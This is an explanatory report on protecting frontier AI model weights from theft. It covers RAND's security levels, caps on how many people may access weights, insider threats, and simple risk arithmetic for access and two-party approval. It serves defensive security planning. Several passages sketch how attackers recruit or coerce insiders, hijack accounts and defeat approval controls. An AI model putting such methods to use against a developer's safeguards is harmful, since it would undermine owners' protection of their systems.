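# Reducing the number of copies of model weights and the people with access to them

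## What are model weights, and who could steal them?

To make a model harder to steal, an AI company can restrict access to its weights, the files that make up the trained model. The company keeps the files in fewer places, lets fewer people read them, and gives everyone else software that lets them use or study the model without getting the files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) sets out a detailed version of this proposal. The study, published by the American research organization RAND, is based on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Later work has kept its terms for classes of attacker and levels of security.

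### The files and their value

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It turns the text into lists of numbers, passes those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers the model uses to multiply and add to those lists. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts all of them over an enormous body of text to improve the model's predictions. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them.

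The size of the files follows from two figures: how many weights there are, and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. Take a model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each:

$$500 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 1 \text{ TB}.$$

Rounding every weight to 4 bits cuts this to 250 GB. The rounded model is somewhat worse, but RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently and advises defenders to assume that a thief would accept one. Either version fits on a portable drive, but both are much larger than the documents and code that most corporate spies look for, so the defender has a chance of noticing the transfer. In 2024, RAND estimated that some frontier models (the most capable of their time) were 1 TB or more and expected them to grow.

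Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need hardware. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the 250 GB version fits on four chips and the full terabyte on thirteen. Either would be a modest purchase for a company and trivial for a state.

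A thief also has to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND thinks an attacker might work this out from the structure of the weights. In a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that the weights do not always reveal the whole architecture and that the thief needs some skill in machine learning, but he considered these obstacles small compared with the cost of training.

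Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor what people ask of it and cut off those who misuse it, but it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. Whoever holds the weights can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* points out that a thief could then pass the unrestricted version on to others. The developer would have no way to recall it, just as Meta could not recall the weights of its Llama model after someone published them in 2023.

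Models age quickly. When Rodriguez raised the argument that a stolen one therefore soon loses its value, Nevo answered that it depends on what the thief wants. A state competing for economic advantage would see the stolen model overtaken by the next generation, though it might have gained years in the meantime. For someone who wants to do a specific terrible thing, a model that can help with it stays useful however good its successors become. The second point seems stronger, since it does not depend on how fast the field moves.

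Developers have other secrets besides weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, examines the techniques and know-how behind the models, some of which an employee could give away in a short conversation. A stolen technique is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works immediately. Weights are also easier to guard, because they are bulky, nobody can memorize them, and a company can gather them on a few servers. The case for restricting access depends on those physical facts, and it would weaken if much smaller models became dangerous.

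### Where the weights are, and who touches them

Every complete set of weights counts as a copy, whether it is in storage, in a backup or in the memory of a machine answering users. A large developer therefore has many copies of the same model, and different people work close to each one. RAND sorts the places where a model needs protection into five environments.

During training, the weights change constantly, and the training software saves a full copy of them at intervals so that a hardware failure does not force the run to start over. The researchers who run the job, the engineers who keep the chips working, and the administrators of the storage system can normally access each copy.

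In the *research* environment, staff fine-tune existing large models, which means training them a little further for some purpose, or study their internal workings, which is called interpretability. Copies tend to become hard to control here. RAND observes that researchers may copy the weights to a separate server for their own use, so a company can have untracked copies on its network. RAND also notes that much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its user the full weights.

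*Internal deployment* means that the company's own employees use the model in their work. Most of them type into a tool and never handle the weight files. Infrastructure engineers set up the machines behind the tool, and automated accounts (logins that belong to programs) load the weights onto those machines.

*Public deployment* is similar but on a larger scale. A service with many users loads the same weights onto many groups of machines at once, and if the developer rents those machines, the cloud company's staff look after the buildings and hardware. The cloud company may also hold the weights itself. OpenAI stated in October 2023 that it shared its unreleased weights with nobody outside the company except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That statement gives little indication of how many people at either company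 could open the files.

The last environment is *on-premises deployment*, in which another organization runs the model on its own equipment. That organization's administrators are then responsible for a copy of the weights, and the developer has to rely on their discipline or on technical protections it built in beforehand.

Counts of "people with access" usually pay too little attention to automated accounts. A program that copies weights from storage to a serving machine must be able to read them, and anyone who gets hold of that program's credentials can read them too. A company with only ten authorized employees may therefore have many more than ten accounts that a thief could use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies also increasingly worry about internal coding assistants, which can read large parts of a company's code and may show restricted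 material to employees who aren't authorized to see it.

The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that each person and program gets only the access their task requires. For example, an engineer who restarts failed servers may not open the weight files stored on them.

How far a company can take the rule depends on which tasks require access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements for the highest level of protection, lists training, everyday running of the model, fine-tuning and interpretability as work that needs direct access. These tasks make up most of what an AI company does. RAND, however, holds that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights. The two positions are compatible because a computer must read the weights to run a model, but the researcher who sends it a question or a training job can often work without seeing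 them. Interpretability is harder to do this way because researchers want to examine the weights themselves.

### Five classes of attacker

Whether a company's protection is good enough depends on who is trying to steal the weights. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, intended to stop it. The budgets and staff numbers below are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

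| Attacker class | People, time and money | Example | Matching level, with one measure it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: a log of every access to the weights |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: weights only on servers, never on laptops |
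| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and much more access | A criminal hacking group; a disgruntled employee | SL3: software that makes copying hard even for authorized users |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with the resources of a state | A state-sponsored group stealing commercial secrets | SL4: hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data |
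| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state considers most important | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network |

Each attacker class includes the abilities of the classes below it, and each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. An OC4 attacker has a larger budget than an OC3 attacker and can send people as well as software. It may also have legal cover for its crimes and access to a country's communications networks. RAND estimates that the most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

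RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, but SL5 only as a system for which someone could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. All of this is expert judgment, and the evidence is weaker for the higher levels. Nevo told Rodriguez that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and understand them well, while most operations by states never become public. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo rejects both views, pointing to states that broke through good commercial security and to secrets that states wanted but failed to get. A claim that a measure "stops OC2" is therefore fairly solid, while the same claim about OC4 is closer to an informed guess.

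### Insiders

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because the two cost about the same to defend against, and Nevo adds that many of the defenses overlap. A researcher with a grudge lacks a syndicate's million dollars and ten people but has a valid login. Syndicates often know of unpublished software flaws that let them past the outer defenses, so in both cases the defender must assume that the attacker is already partly inside.

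As a result, SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND acknowledges this and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 can probably stop an outsider with $10,000, but it has no particular assurance against its own staff. SL3 does cover insiders, but only those of modest means. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service has the backing of an OC4 or OC5 organization.

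The word "insider" covers people in very different situations. A *malicious insider* chooses to take the weights, whether for money, out of resentment or from conviction. Cuban recruiters approached Ana Montes, who passed American intelligence to Cuba from 1985 to 2001, because she openly disagreed with US policy in Central America. A well-funded attacker can also train a candidate and send them to apply for a job. Recruiters rarely ask anyone openly to betray an employer. They prefer to tell a story that fits the person's existing views. An employee who thinks AI should belong to everyone, or should develop more slowly, may see handing over a file as a public service and never learn whom they helped.

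The *coerced insider* acts under threat. RAND mentions accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Nevo describes a more gradual method, in which the recruiter first asks for small favors that break a rule but seem unimportant, and later threatens to report the insider for them.

The third case is the *honest employee whose account is taken over*. An attacker has stolen a password or broken into a laptop and now works under the employee's name, and the employee may not know. One of RAND's examples is the password-manager company LastPass, where attackers hacked an employee's home computer and then took the contents of a corporate vault. The attacker is an outsider, but on the company's systems the activity looks like an authorized user's normal work. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to employees who mean no harm,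 through mistakes and careless habits as well as stolen credentials.

Choosing trustworthy people protects a company mainly against the first of these. Colleagues can help there too. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that looked at cases where courts convicted an employee of taking data, and in almost 40 percent of them people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. But a background check at hiring cannot detect a threat that arrives three years later, and a stolen account involves no change in the employee's behavior for colleagues to notice. RAND expects measures against insiders to work against impostors as well, and the first it names is reducing the number of people with authorized access to the weights.

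## What exactly is proposed, and how many people and copies would remain?

In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, described the proposal as three steps. A company first moves every copy of the weights into systems where it can control and record access. It then reduces the number of people who can read the files. Finally, it builds narrow interfaces, software that lets people work with a model without being able to copy it. Centralizing comes first because a company cannot restrict access to copies it has lost track of. The interfaces make the reduction in access workable, since Nevo accepts that hundreds of people at a large AI company need to work with the weights in some way.

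The proposal covers only models that a company considers worth protecting. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them.

### The rules at each level

RAND spreads the rules over its five cumulative security levels.

| Level | Where the weights may be | Who may reach them | Making another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly in a cloud provider's data centers, encrypted | Groups of employees who need them | No specific rule |
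| SL2 | Only on servers with access control and encryption | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Software blocks forbidden copies, or staff regularly search for them |
| SL3 | A small number of centrally managed locations | 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | Several people approve each copy, including an executive |
| SL4 | Setups physically separate from the outside world | The SL3 caps; no one or two people can get to the machines without further approval | The SL3 approvals, and only into another separate setup |
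| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that cannot output the weights | The SL3 caps; nobody works with the system alone | The SL3 approvals; RAND leaves open whether one device may copy to another |

SL2 is the first level with a rule about copies: nobody may save the weights as an ordinary file on an ordinary disk. People who work with the weights must confirm their identity with a physical security key, and do so again after a short period such as 60 seconds. The system records what they do in a log that nobody can edit. But SL2 hardly reduces the number of people with access, because RAND restricts access to "relevant" employees and then counts the full development team as relevant.

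The reduction in copies comes at SL3, where employees and researchers can no longer copy the weights just for convenience. When the company needs a new copy, for instance to open a data center, several people must approve it, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They set the number of copies in advance, and every copy must stay inside the access control system. The machines that hold the weights may not run less secure applications or serve other organizations.

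RAND does not say how small the "small number" of locations should be. It mentions that training, research and production might each have their own copy, which suggests at least three. It also sets no maximum number of copies. A storage location is a place under one set of access rules and administrators, and it can contain many copies. If a company serves a 250 GB model on groups of four H100 chips, each group has a full set of weights in memory, so a data center with 10,000 chips could hold 2,500 copies. SL3 permits all of them if the right people authorized them. The rule therefore eliminates stray copies and reduces the number of places a company has to guard, but a popular model will still exist in thousands of copies.

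The same is true at the higher levels. At SL4, a protected setup can be a single machine or a whole data center, and a company may have several. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements. At SL5, it expects training and much of the research to happen on a completely isolated network. To serve users, it proposes tamperproof devices that run and fine-tune a model but have no function for releasing its weights. RAND knew of no such device, and a large service would need many of them.

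At SL4 and SL5, RAND keeps the same caps on the number of people with access and relies on isolation and closer supervision to defend against states. At SL4, for example, anyone with direct access to the weights would go through a program comparable to the one the United States uses to check the reliability of staff who work with nuclear weapons.

### Caps of 100, 50 and 20

The three caps at SL3 apply to different kinds of access.

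- Up to 100 people may run any code they like on the weights through an interface with an output limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time.
- Up to 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. They can read every number in the files, but they do so in a secured room with no outside connections and no storage devices going in or out.
- Up to 20 people may make copies of the weights, subject to the approvals for each copy.

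No cap applies to people who only send the model questions, and they may include the general public. RAND also gives no number for users of interfaces that the security team has checked and found hard to abuse, such as one for fine-tuning, but it reserves these interfaces for trusted researchers.

RAND also does not explain whether one person can count toward several caps. The total would be 100 people if the groups of 50 and 20 are both part of the group of 100, and 170 if none of the groups overlap. Either number would be a large cut for the companies Nevo described in 2024. He said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously, and he thought this was far too many.

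The kind of access changes even more than the number of people. Under SL3, nobody can open the weight files from an ordinary work computer. Someone in the group of 100 gets only the data that fits through the output limit. Someone in the group of 50 cannot carry data out of the room, and someone in the group of 20 needs other people's approval. If these controls work as intended, no employee acting alone can take the weights.

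The caps are round numbers, and RAND does not derive them. In the same appendix, it suggests 50 accounts as an example for output-limited access, which it elsewhere allows for 100 people. The caps also don't vary with company size. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in late 2023, according to VentureBeat, so a cap of 100 would have allowed access for about a third of its staff. At a company ten times larger, the same cap would allow access for about 3 percent. The caps seem best read as an order of magnitude.

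They also leave out automated accounts. For programs, RAND requires any code that accesses the weights to be simple and to use as little outside software as possible, but it does not limit how many accounts such programs may have.

### Temporary access

SL3 also bans persistent access, so nobody may keep a standing right to reach the weights. RAND states the rule in one line and gives two examples. Permissions can expire unless someone renews them, though RAND does not set a renewal period. Employees can also view sensitive code in a web browser instead of downloading it, which leaves them nothing to use once their permission ends.

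The ban on permanent permissions means that fewer people have access on a given day than are authorized to get it. Suppose a company authorizes 100 people, and each needs the weights one week in ten. With permanent permissions, a thief who takes over any of the 100 accounts can get to the weights immediately. If permissions last a week instead, only about ten accounts have access on a given day. A thief who has stolen one of the other 90 must request access, which leaves a record and may prompt a question from a colleague. Expiry also ends access for people who have changed jobs and whose permissions nobody remembered to cancel.

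Limiting access does much less to stop an employee who has a good reason to request it and plans to misuse it. For that case, SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code and security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect. It also requires employees with access to the weights to go through extensive screening every six months.

### Where the numbers come from

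RAND lists 32 interviews as the source of the expert judgments behind its levels, though its conclusion says 31. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had done so before, so more than half had experience inside such companies. Six came from government and six from the information security industry. Only two specialized in insider threats, the threat that a cut in access addresses most directly.

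The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Most experts commented on fewer than half of them. RAND then placed each defense at the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1. For example, if the experts thought a criminal group could plausibly use a method but a lone professional could not, the defense against it would start at SL3.

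This procedure can explain why a measure belongs at SL3 rather than SL2, but it cannot produce a number like 50. Such details came from repeated rounds of comment and compromise, and RAND says it followed no strict formula. It had no data on whether companies with fewer authorized people lose their weights less often, and could hardly have had any, since it knew of only one or two leaks of a leading model. RAND expects its benchmarks to need correction and warns that the experts may not all support every recommendation.

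Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was not necessary, feasible or justified. RAND does not report how many experts took each side.

Critics make three different objections to the cut. The first is that it is unnecessary because other defenses can protect the weights. The second is that it is infeasible because the company could not function after it. The third is that, even if the cut would work and a company could manage it, it is unjustified because the loss to research is too large.

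RAND's caps look like a compromise between the two sides. Of the three groups, only the 20 people who can make copies would fit within the "low tens". RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, which seems right. If "access" means being able to open the files on a networked computer, SL3 reduces the number of people with access to zero, which is fewer than the stricter experts asked for. But people would then have to do their jobs through the interfaces, and the experts also disagreed about whether they could. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

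### Earlier versions of the idea

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) recommends "two-party control" for all systems that developers use to build, train, host or deploy frontier models. No one would have persistent access to critical systems. An employee who needed to get in would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive access for a limited time. Such rules are much older than AI, and the post cites vaults that open only when two people use two keys, along with similar practices in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. Anthropic was still introducing the rule itself at that point, but noted that major technology companies already used it widely. It later included two-party authorization for access to weights among the more than 100 controls described in its *Activating ASL3 Protections*.

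Anthropic's version of temporary access is stricter than RAND's, because a colleague has to agree each time. But the 2023 post sets no limit on how many copies may exist or how many people may ask for access, so a company with a thousand engineers could follow it and let all of them request the weights.

Meta made a looser commitment, also before the final RAND study. According to VentureBeat, it promised to give access to its unreleased frontier weights only to people "whose job function requires" it, which is again the principle of least privilege. How much this restricts access depends on how Meta designs its jobs, and it could keep the promise without removing anyone's access.

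RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the full study in 2024. The full study goes further than either company's statement because it specifies how many people can have access, sets rules for making copies, and ties both to a class of attacker. An outsider can check a company against "no more than 20 people can make copies" much more easily than against "only those who need it". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) takes its definition of the highest security level from RAND.

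### The reputation for being cheap and urgent

In the summary of its study, RAND (2024) lists eight urgent priorities for AI companies, out of 167 recommendations by Nevo's count. Two of them make up this measure: centralizing all copies of the weights in a limited number of controlled and monitored systems, and reducing the number of people authorized to access the weights. The cut in access depends on a third priority, hardening the interfaces against theft. The other five are a security plan focused on theft of the weights, programs against insider threats, several layers of defense, realistic test attacks by outside specialists, and confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip.

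RAND chose these eight because it considered them critical to the security of the weights, judged that companies could achieve most of them within about a year if they made them a priority, and found that frontier companies had not yet fully adopted them. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, later estimated that most of these companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, where the caps begin.

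The claim about a year concerns time, not money, and assumes that the company makes the work a priority, which could mean taking good engineers off other projects. It covers "most" of the eight measures, but RAND does not say which, although it does single out confidential computing as harder than the others. Reducing access is probably among the feasible measures, but RAND does not say that a company could reach the caps of 100, 50 and 20 within a year.

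Nevo told Rodriguez in an interview that the measure involves "a very painful tradeoff", and RAND never calls it cheap. Anthropic comes closest to doing so in a 2023 post, where it writes that even new AI companies without large resources can adopt its controls, but it is referring to the approval rule. Asking a colleague for permission takes a small company little effort, whereas a cap on the number of people with access may force it to build new research tools.

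The idea that the measure has high leverage may come from the general case for protecting weights. RAND calls the weights a "critical leverage point" because they combine everything a developer spent on training and are easier to protect than its ideas. The AI policy writer Miles Brundage also considers them a good target for protection in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, which answers people who think that no one can protect AI systems from capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. These are reasons to protect the weights in some way, but they do not show that cutting access does more for the money than, say, better test attacks.

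No one appears to have published a cost figure for reducing the number of people or copies. RAND asked experts which measures they would most advocate after considering benefits and costs, including lost productivity, but its study contains no estimates based on their answers. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 data centers, a much larger project, would require tens of billions of dollars. He also recommends strict access controls and hardened interfaces but gives no price for them.

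The work involved in reducing access probably depends on whose access a company removes. Some employees will have permissions they no longer use, and an administrator can cancel those in minutes. Removing access from an interpretability researcher who reads the weights every day is harder, because the company must first build a substitute for that access and then maintain it. The last ten removals might therefore take far more work than the first hundred. Reducing access could be easy for a company that has never cleaned up its permissions but hard for one that is trying to get from 120 people to 100.

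RAND's experts did not agree that this measure provides most of the protection, either. They agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which ones matter most, and they differed more widely at the higher levels. They overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-built basic security systems are needed and that confidential computing is promising, but they disagreed about the number of authorized people, among other things. RAND calls both reducing that number and hardening the interfaces critical components of protection against insiders.

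When Rodriguez asked for the most important thing companies should do, Nevo warned that security depends on the weakest link and that a handful of measures can't provide it. The first measure he then named was reducing and hardening access, which he called "a very obvious one".

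## How much does the risk fall when fewer people have access?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether a company has to cut access to the low tens of people. Simple arithmetic resolves part of this disagreement. The rest depends on how likely a thief is to get in through any one person with access, which nobody has measured.

### A simple model

Suppose that *n* people have access to the weights, and that in any year each of them has the same probability *p* of betraying the company or losing control of their account to an attacker. Suppose also that one person's failure makes nobody else's more likely. One person then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one person fails is

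$$R = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| People with access | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |

All three values of *p* are assumptions. With the middle value, 0.1 percent, a company that goes from 1,000 people to 100 cuts its yearly risk from 63 percent to 9.5 percent, and going to 20 cuts it to 2 percent. When *n* times *p* is well below 1, the risk is close to *np*, so a tenfold cut in people gives nearly a tenfold cut in risk. When *np* is large, the first cuts do little to reduce the risk. At *p* = 1 percent, a company that removes 900 of its 1,000 people still has a 63 percent chance of a failure each year.

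Under the approximation *np*, halving *p* reduces the risk as much as halving *n*. A company could in principle get the same benefit from better vetting or stronger logins as from removing people.

*R* is the chance that somebody with access fails. A failure doesn't always lead to theft of the weights, because an output limit or a locked room may still stop an insider. The risk also accumulates over time. At *p* = 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in five years is 39 percent with 100 people and 9.5 percent with 20.

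The model unrealistically gives everyone the same *p*. When a company cuts access, it keeps the people who work with the weights most, whom a recruiter would probably have chosen anyway. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people each have a yearly probability of 0.55 percent and the other 900 have 0.05 percent, which keeps the average at 0.1 percent. If the company removes the 900, its risk falls to 42 percent, rather than the 9.5 percent calculated with an equal *p*. The model can also underestimate how much the risk falls. A forgotten account may be easier to steal than a busy one, because its owner won't notice a strange login.

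### Attackers who choose their targets

The formula suits dangers that arise person by person, such as grudges, debts and careless clicks. It suits a recruiter much less well. Suppose a foreign service can approach only 20 people before it runs out of time or somebody reports it, and each approach has a 2 percent chance of working. Its chance of getting at least one helper is

$$1-0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

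This attacker's chance of success is the same whether 1,000 people have access or 20. Only a cut below 20 would start to reduce it. With ten people left to approach, the chance would be 18 percent.

A patient intelligence service might manage 200 approaches rather than 20. According to RAND, a common first approach is an attractive business or academic proposal, often made at a professional conference, and someone who turns it down may see nothing to report. With 200 approaches, the service would succeed 98 percent of the time against a company where 1,000 people have access, but still only 33 percent of the time where 20 do. The benefit of cutting access therefore depends heavily on how many approaches the attacker can make.

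The reduction in risk also depends on whether the attacker knows whom to approach. If 20 of a company's 1,000 employees have access and the attacker approaches 20 employees at random, the chance of success drops below 1 percent, because most of them have no access to give. In practice, job titles and published papers reveal a good deal about who has access. Still, a small group whose members don't advertise their access is better protected than its size alone would suggest, and RAND asks companies at SL4 to treat details of the weight security system as sensitive.

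Attackers may also put more effort into each person when the group is smaller. An operation with $10 million, RAND's figure for OC4, could spend $10,000 on each of 1,000 people or $500,000 on each of 20. The larger sum pays for years spent befriending someone, or for breaking into their home. But with 20 people, the attacker would have to raise *p* from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent to bring the yearly risk back to the 63 percent it was with 1,000.

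The defender can also concentrate effort on fewer people. RAND's SL3 includes extensive screening every six months, which means 2,000 screenings a year for 1,000 people and 40 for 20 people. At SL5, RAND recommends physical protection and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten. A company could do that for 20 employees and their families, but it is hard to imagine one doing it for 1,000. This seems to be the best argument for a deep cut, because it applies even to the recruiter who makes 20 approaches. If closer support halves the chance that each approach works, that recruiter's overall chance of success falls from 33 to 18 percent.

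Some failures affect everyone at once. RAND describes a 2023 attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service in which the attackers obtained a cryptographic key and used it to forge logins at dozens of organizations, without having to fool any particular account holder. If a company has a 5 percent yearly chance of such a failure, its total risk is about 14 percent with 100 people (at *p* = 0.1 percent) and about 7 percent with 20. Reducing the number of people further cannot bring the risk below 5 percent.

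### What is known about the probability

Espionage cases provide the longest record. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the US Defense Department, covers about 200 people from 1947 to 2015, roughly three a year. A few million Americans held security clearances for much of that period, so the rate of known spies was around one per million cleared people per year. If that were the right value of *p*, giving 1,000 people access would create a yearly risk of only 0.1 percent, and there would be little reason to remove anyone's access.

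This estimate of *p* is almost certainly too low for model weights. The study could count only spies who were caught, and Ana Montes worked for Cuba for 16 years before her arrest. Most people with a clearance never handle anything that a foreign service badly wants, whereas everyone on a weight access list does. The government also has investigative powers that a private employer lacks. Espionage cases also leave out thefts that use an honest employee's stolen password, which may be the most common problem. The record therefore gives a lower bound for *p*, but it can't show how much higher *p* is at an AI company.

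Studies of insider theft have a similar gap. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (2019), the Defense Department study behind RAND's finding that colleagues had often noticed worrying behavior, covers convicted people in cases from 1985 to 2017. It shows how thieves behaved before their arrest, but not how many honest employees behaved the same way. If one in ten honest people also worried a colleague at some point, security staff would have about 100 false leads to follow up among 1,000 people with access, but only about two among 20. The finding therefore supports smaller groups indirectly, because colleagues' warnings are easier to follow up in a small group, but it doesn't show how often people steal.

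AI companies won't be able to learn *p* from their own records soon enough for the answer to matter. If no insider has stolen the weights in *N* person-years of access, statisticians often use about 3/*N* as the upper limit for *p*, because any higher value would leave less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no thefts. To rule out *p* = 0.1 percent this way, a company with 100 authorized people would need 30 years without a theft, and it would have to be sure that it hadn't missed one.

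In August 2013, the US National Security Agency announced a cut much like the one RAND proposes. Two months earlier, the press had begun publishing stories based on documents taken by Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would cut about 90 percent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work. In the simple model with *p* = 0.1 percent, that cut would lower the risk from 63 to 9.5 percent. But in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of users with privileged access. RAND, citing press reports from 2017, counts American intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

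The agency does not seem to have completed such a cut, so this is better evidence on how hard the cut is to make than on whether it works. The agency had a strong motive, a public promise to keep and a workforce used to strict rules, and it still fell short after three years. That should worry anyone who expects an AI company to make the cut in one year.

The best-documented insider case at a leading AI company involved documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own company.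 In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August a judge overturned part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge acquitted him of espionage because evidence of an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft did not prove that Ding had knowingly worked with the Chinese government, but upheld the theft conviction, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

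The case shows that *p* is not zero even at a company with a large and experienced security team, and that an unskilled theft can go on for most of a year. But nobody can estimate a rate from it without knowing how many other Google employees could have done the same. Since the ruling, a study that counted only convicted spies would leave Ding out, even though he took the files.

It is also weak evidence about the theft of weights. Two thousand pages take up about 2 GB even at a generous megabyte per page, while a 250 GB weight file is 125 times larger and much easier to notice as it leaves the company. A company could hardly have limited those pages to 20 people, because many engineers need to read technical documents to do their jobs, but it can limit access to weights that tightly.

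### Requiring a second person

Under two-party authorization, a second authorized person has to approve a sensitive action such as copying the weights, so one malicious employee is not enough. In the simple model, the chance that at least two of *n* people are malicious is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1},$$

where the last term removes the cases with exactly one. For 100 people and *p* = 0.1 percent, the result is about 0.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for at least one. On paper, the rule cuts the risk by a factor of 20 without taking away anybody's access.

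The approval rule also increases the benefit of giving fewer people access. When *np* is small, the chance of a malicious pair is roughly (*np*)²/2, so it falls with the square of the number of people. Going from 100 people to 20 makes one malicious person about five times less likely and a malicious pair about 25 times less likely. With 1,000 people, the chance of a malicious pair is 26 percent. A company that adopts the rule without limiting access therefore misses most of its potential benefit.

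Two malicious people among 100 also have to find each other. If the system picks the approver at random, a thief has a 1 in 99 chance of getting their accomplice on a given request, but a thief who can choose the approver can pick the accomplice every time.

The benefit is smaller than these figures suggest, partly because recruiting one employee can make it easier to recruit another. A foreign service can ask its first recruit who else might be willing. If it then has a 5 percent chance of recruiting a second, this route alone adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk, doubling it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* repeats advice from the American standards agency NIST to rotate approval duties so that the same two people do not always work together.

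Honest approvers can also approve malicious requests. If the chance of this is *q*, the risk with 100 people is about 0.5 percent plus 9 percent times *q*. The total is 1.4 percent if they approve one malicious request in ten, and 5 percent if they approve half.

Work pressure probably pushes *q* up. An approver who sees 40 legitimate requests a day has little reason to study the next one, and a colleague who asks too many questions slows everyone down. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three safety-engineering methods to an imagined AI company based on public documents. They concluded that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less independent and less well matched to the danger. They also noted that code reviewers judge each change separately, so nobody may notice the combined effect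 of many acceptable changes. Their analysis identifies ways companies can fail but does not measure how often they do, so it gives no value for *q*.

Deception can work even when the approver isn't tired. RAND describes how an attacker could disrupt an important service, expecting staff to bypass some of their own defenses in the rush to repair it. A request for an emergency copy of the weights would look reasonable in that situation. The person making the request may also be honest, and following instructions from someone impersonating a manager.

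The approval software also does not verify that two different people are using the two accounts. An attacker who controls two employees' laptops can make a request from one and approve it from the other in the middle of the night. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that guards the weights and approving it, so that several people have a chance to see the change and block it. RAND also insists that nobody should be able to bypass approval, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files directly. If such a bypass exists, the risk returns to 9.5 percent.

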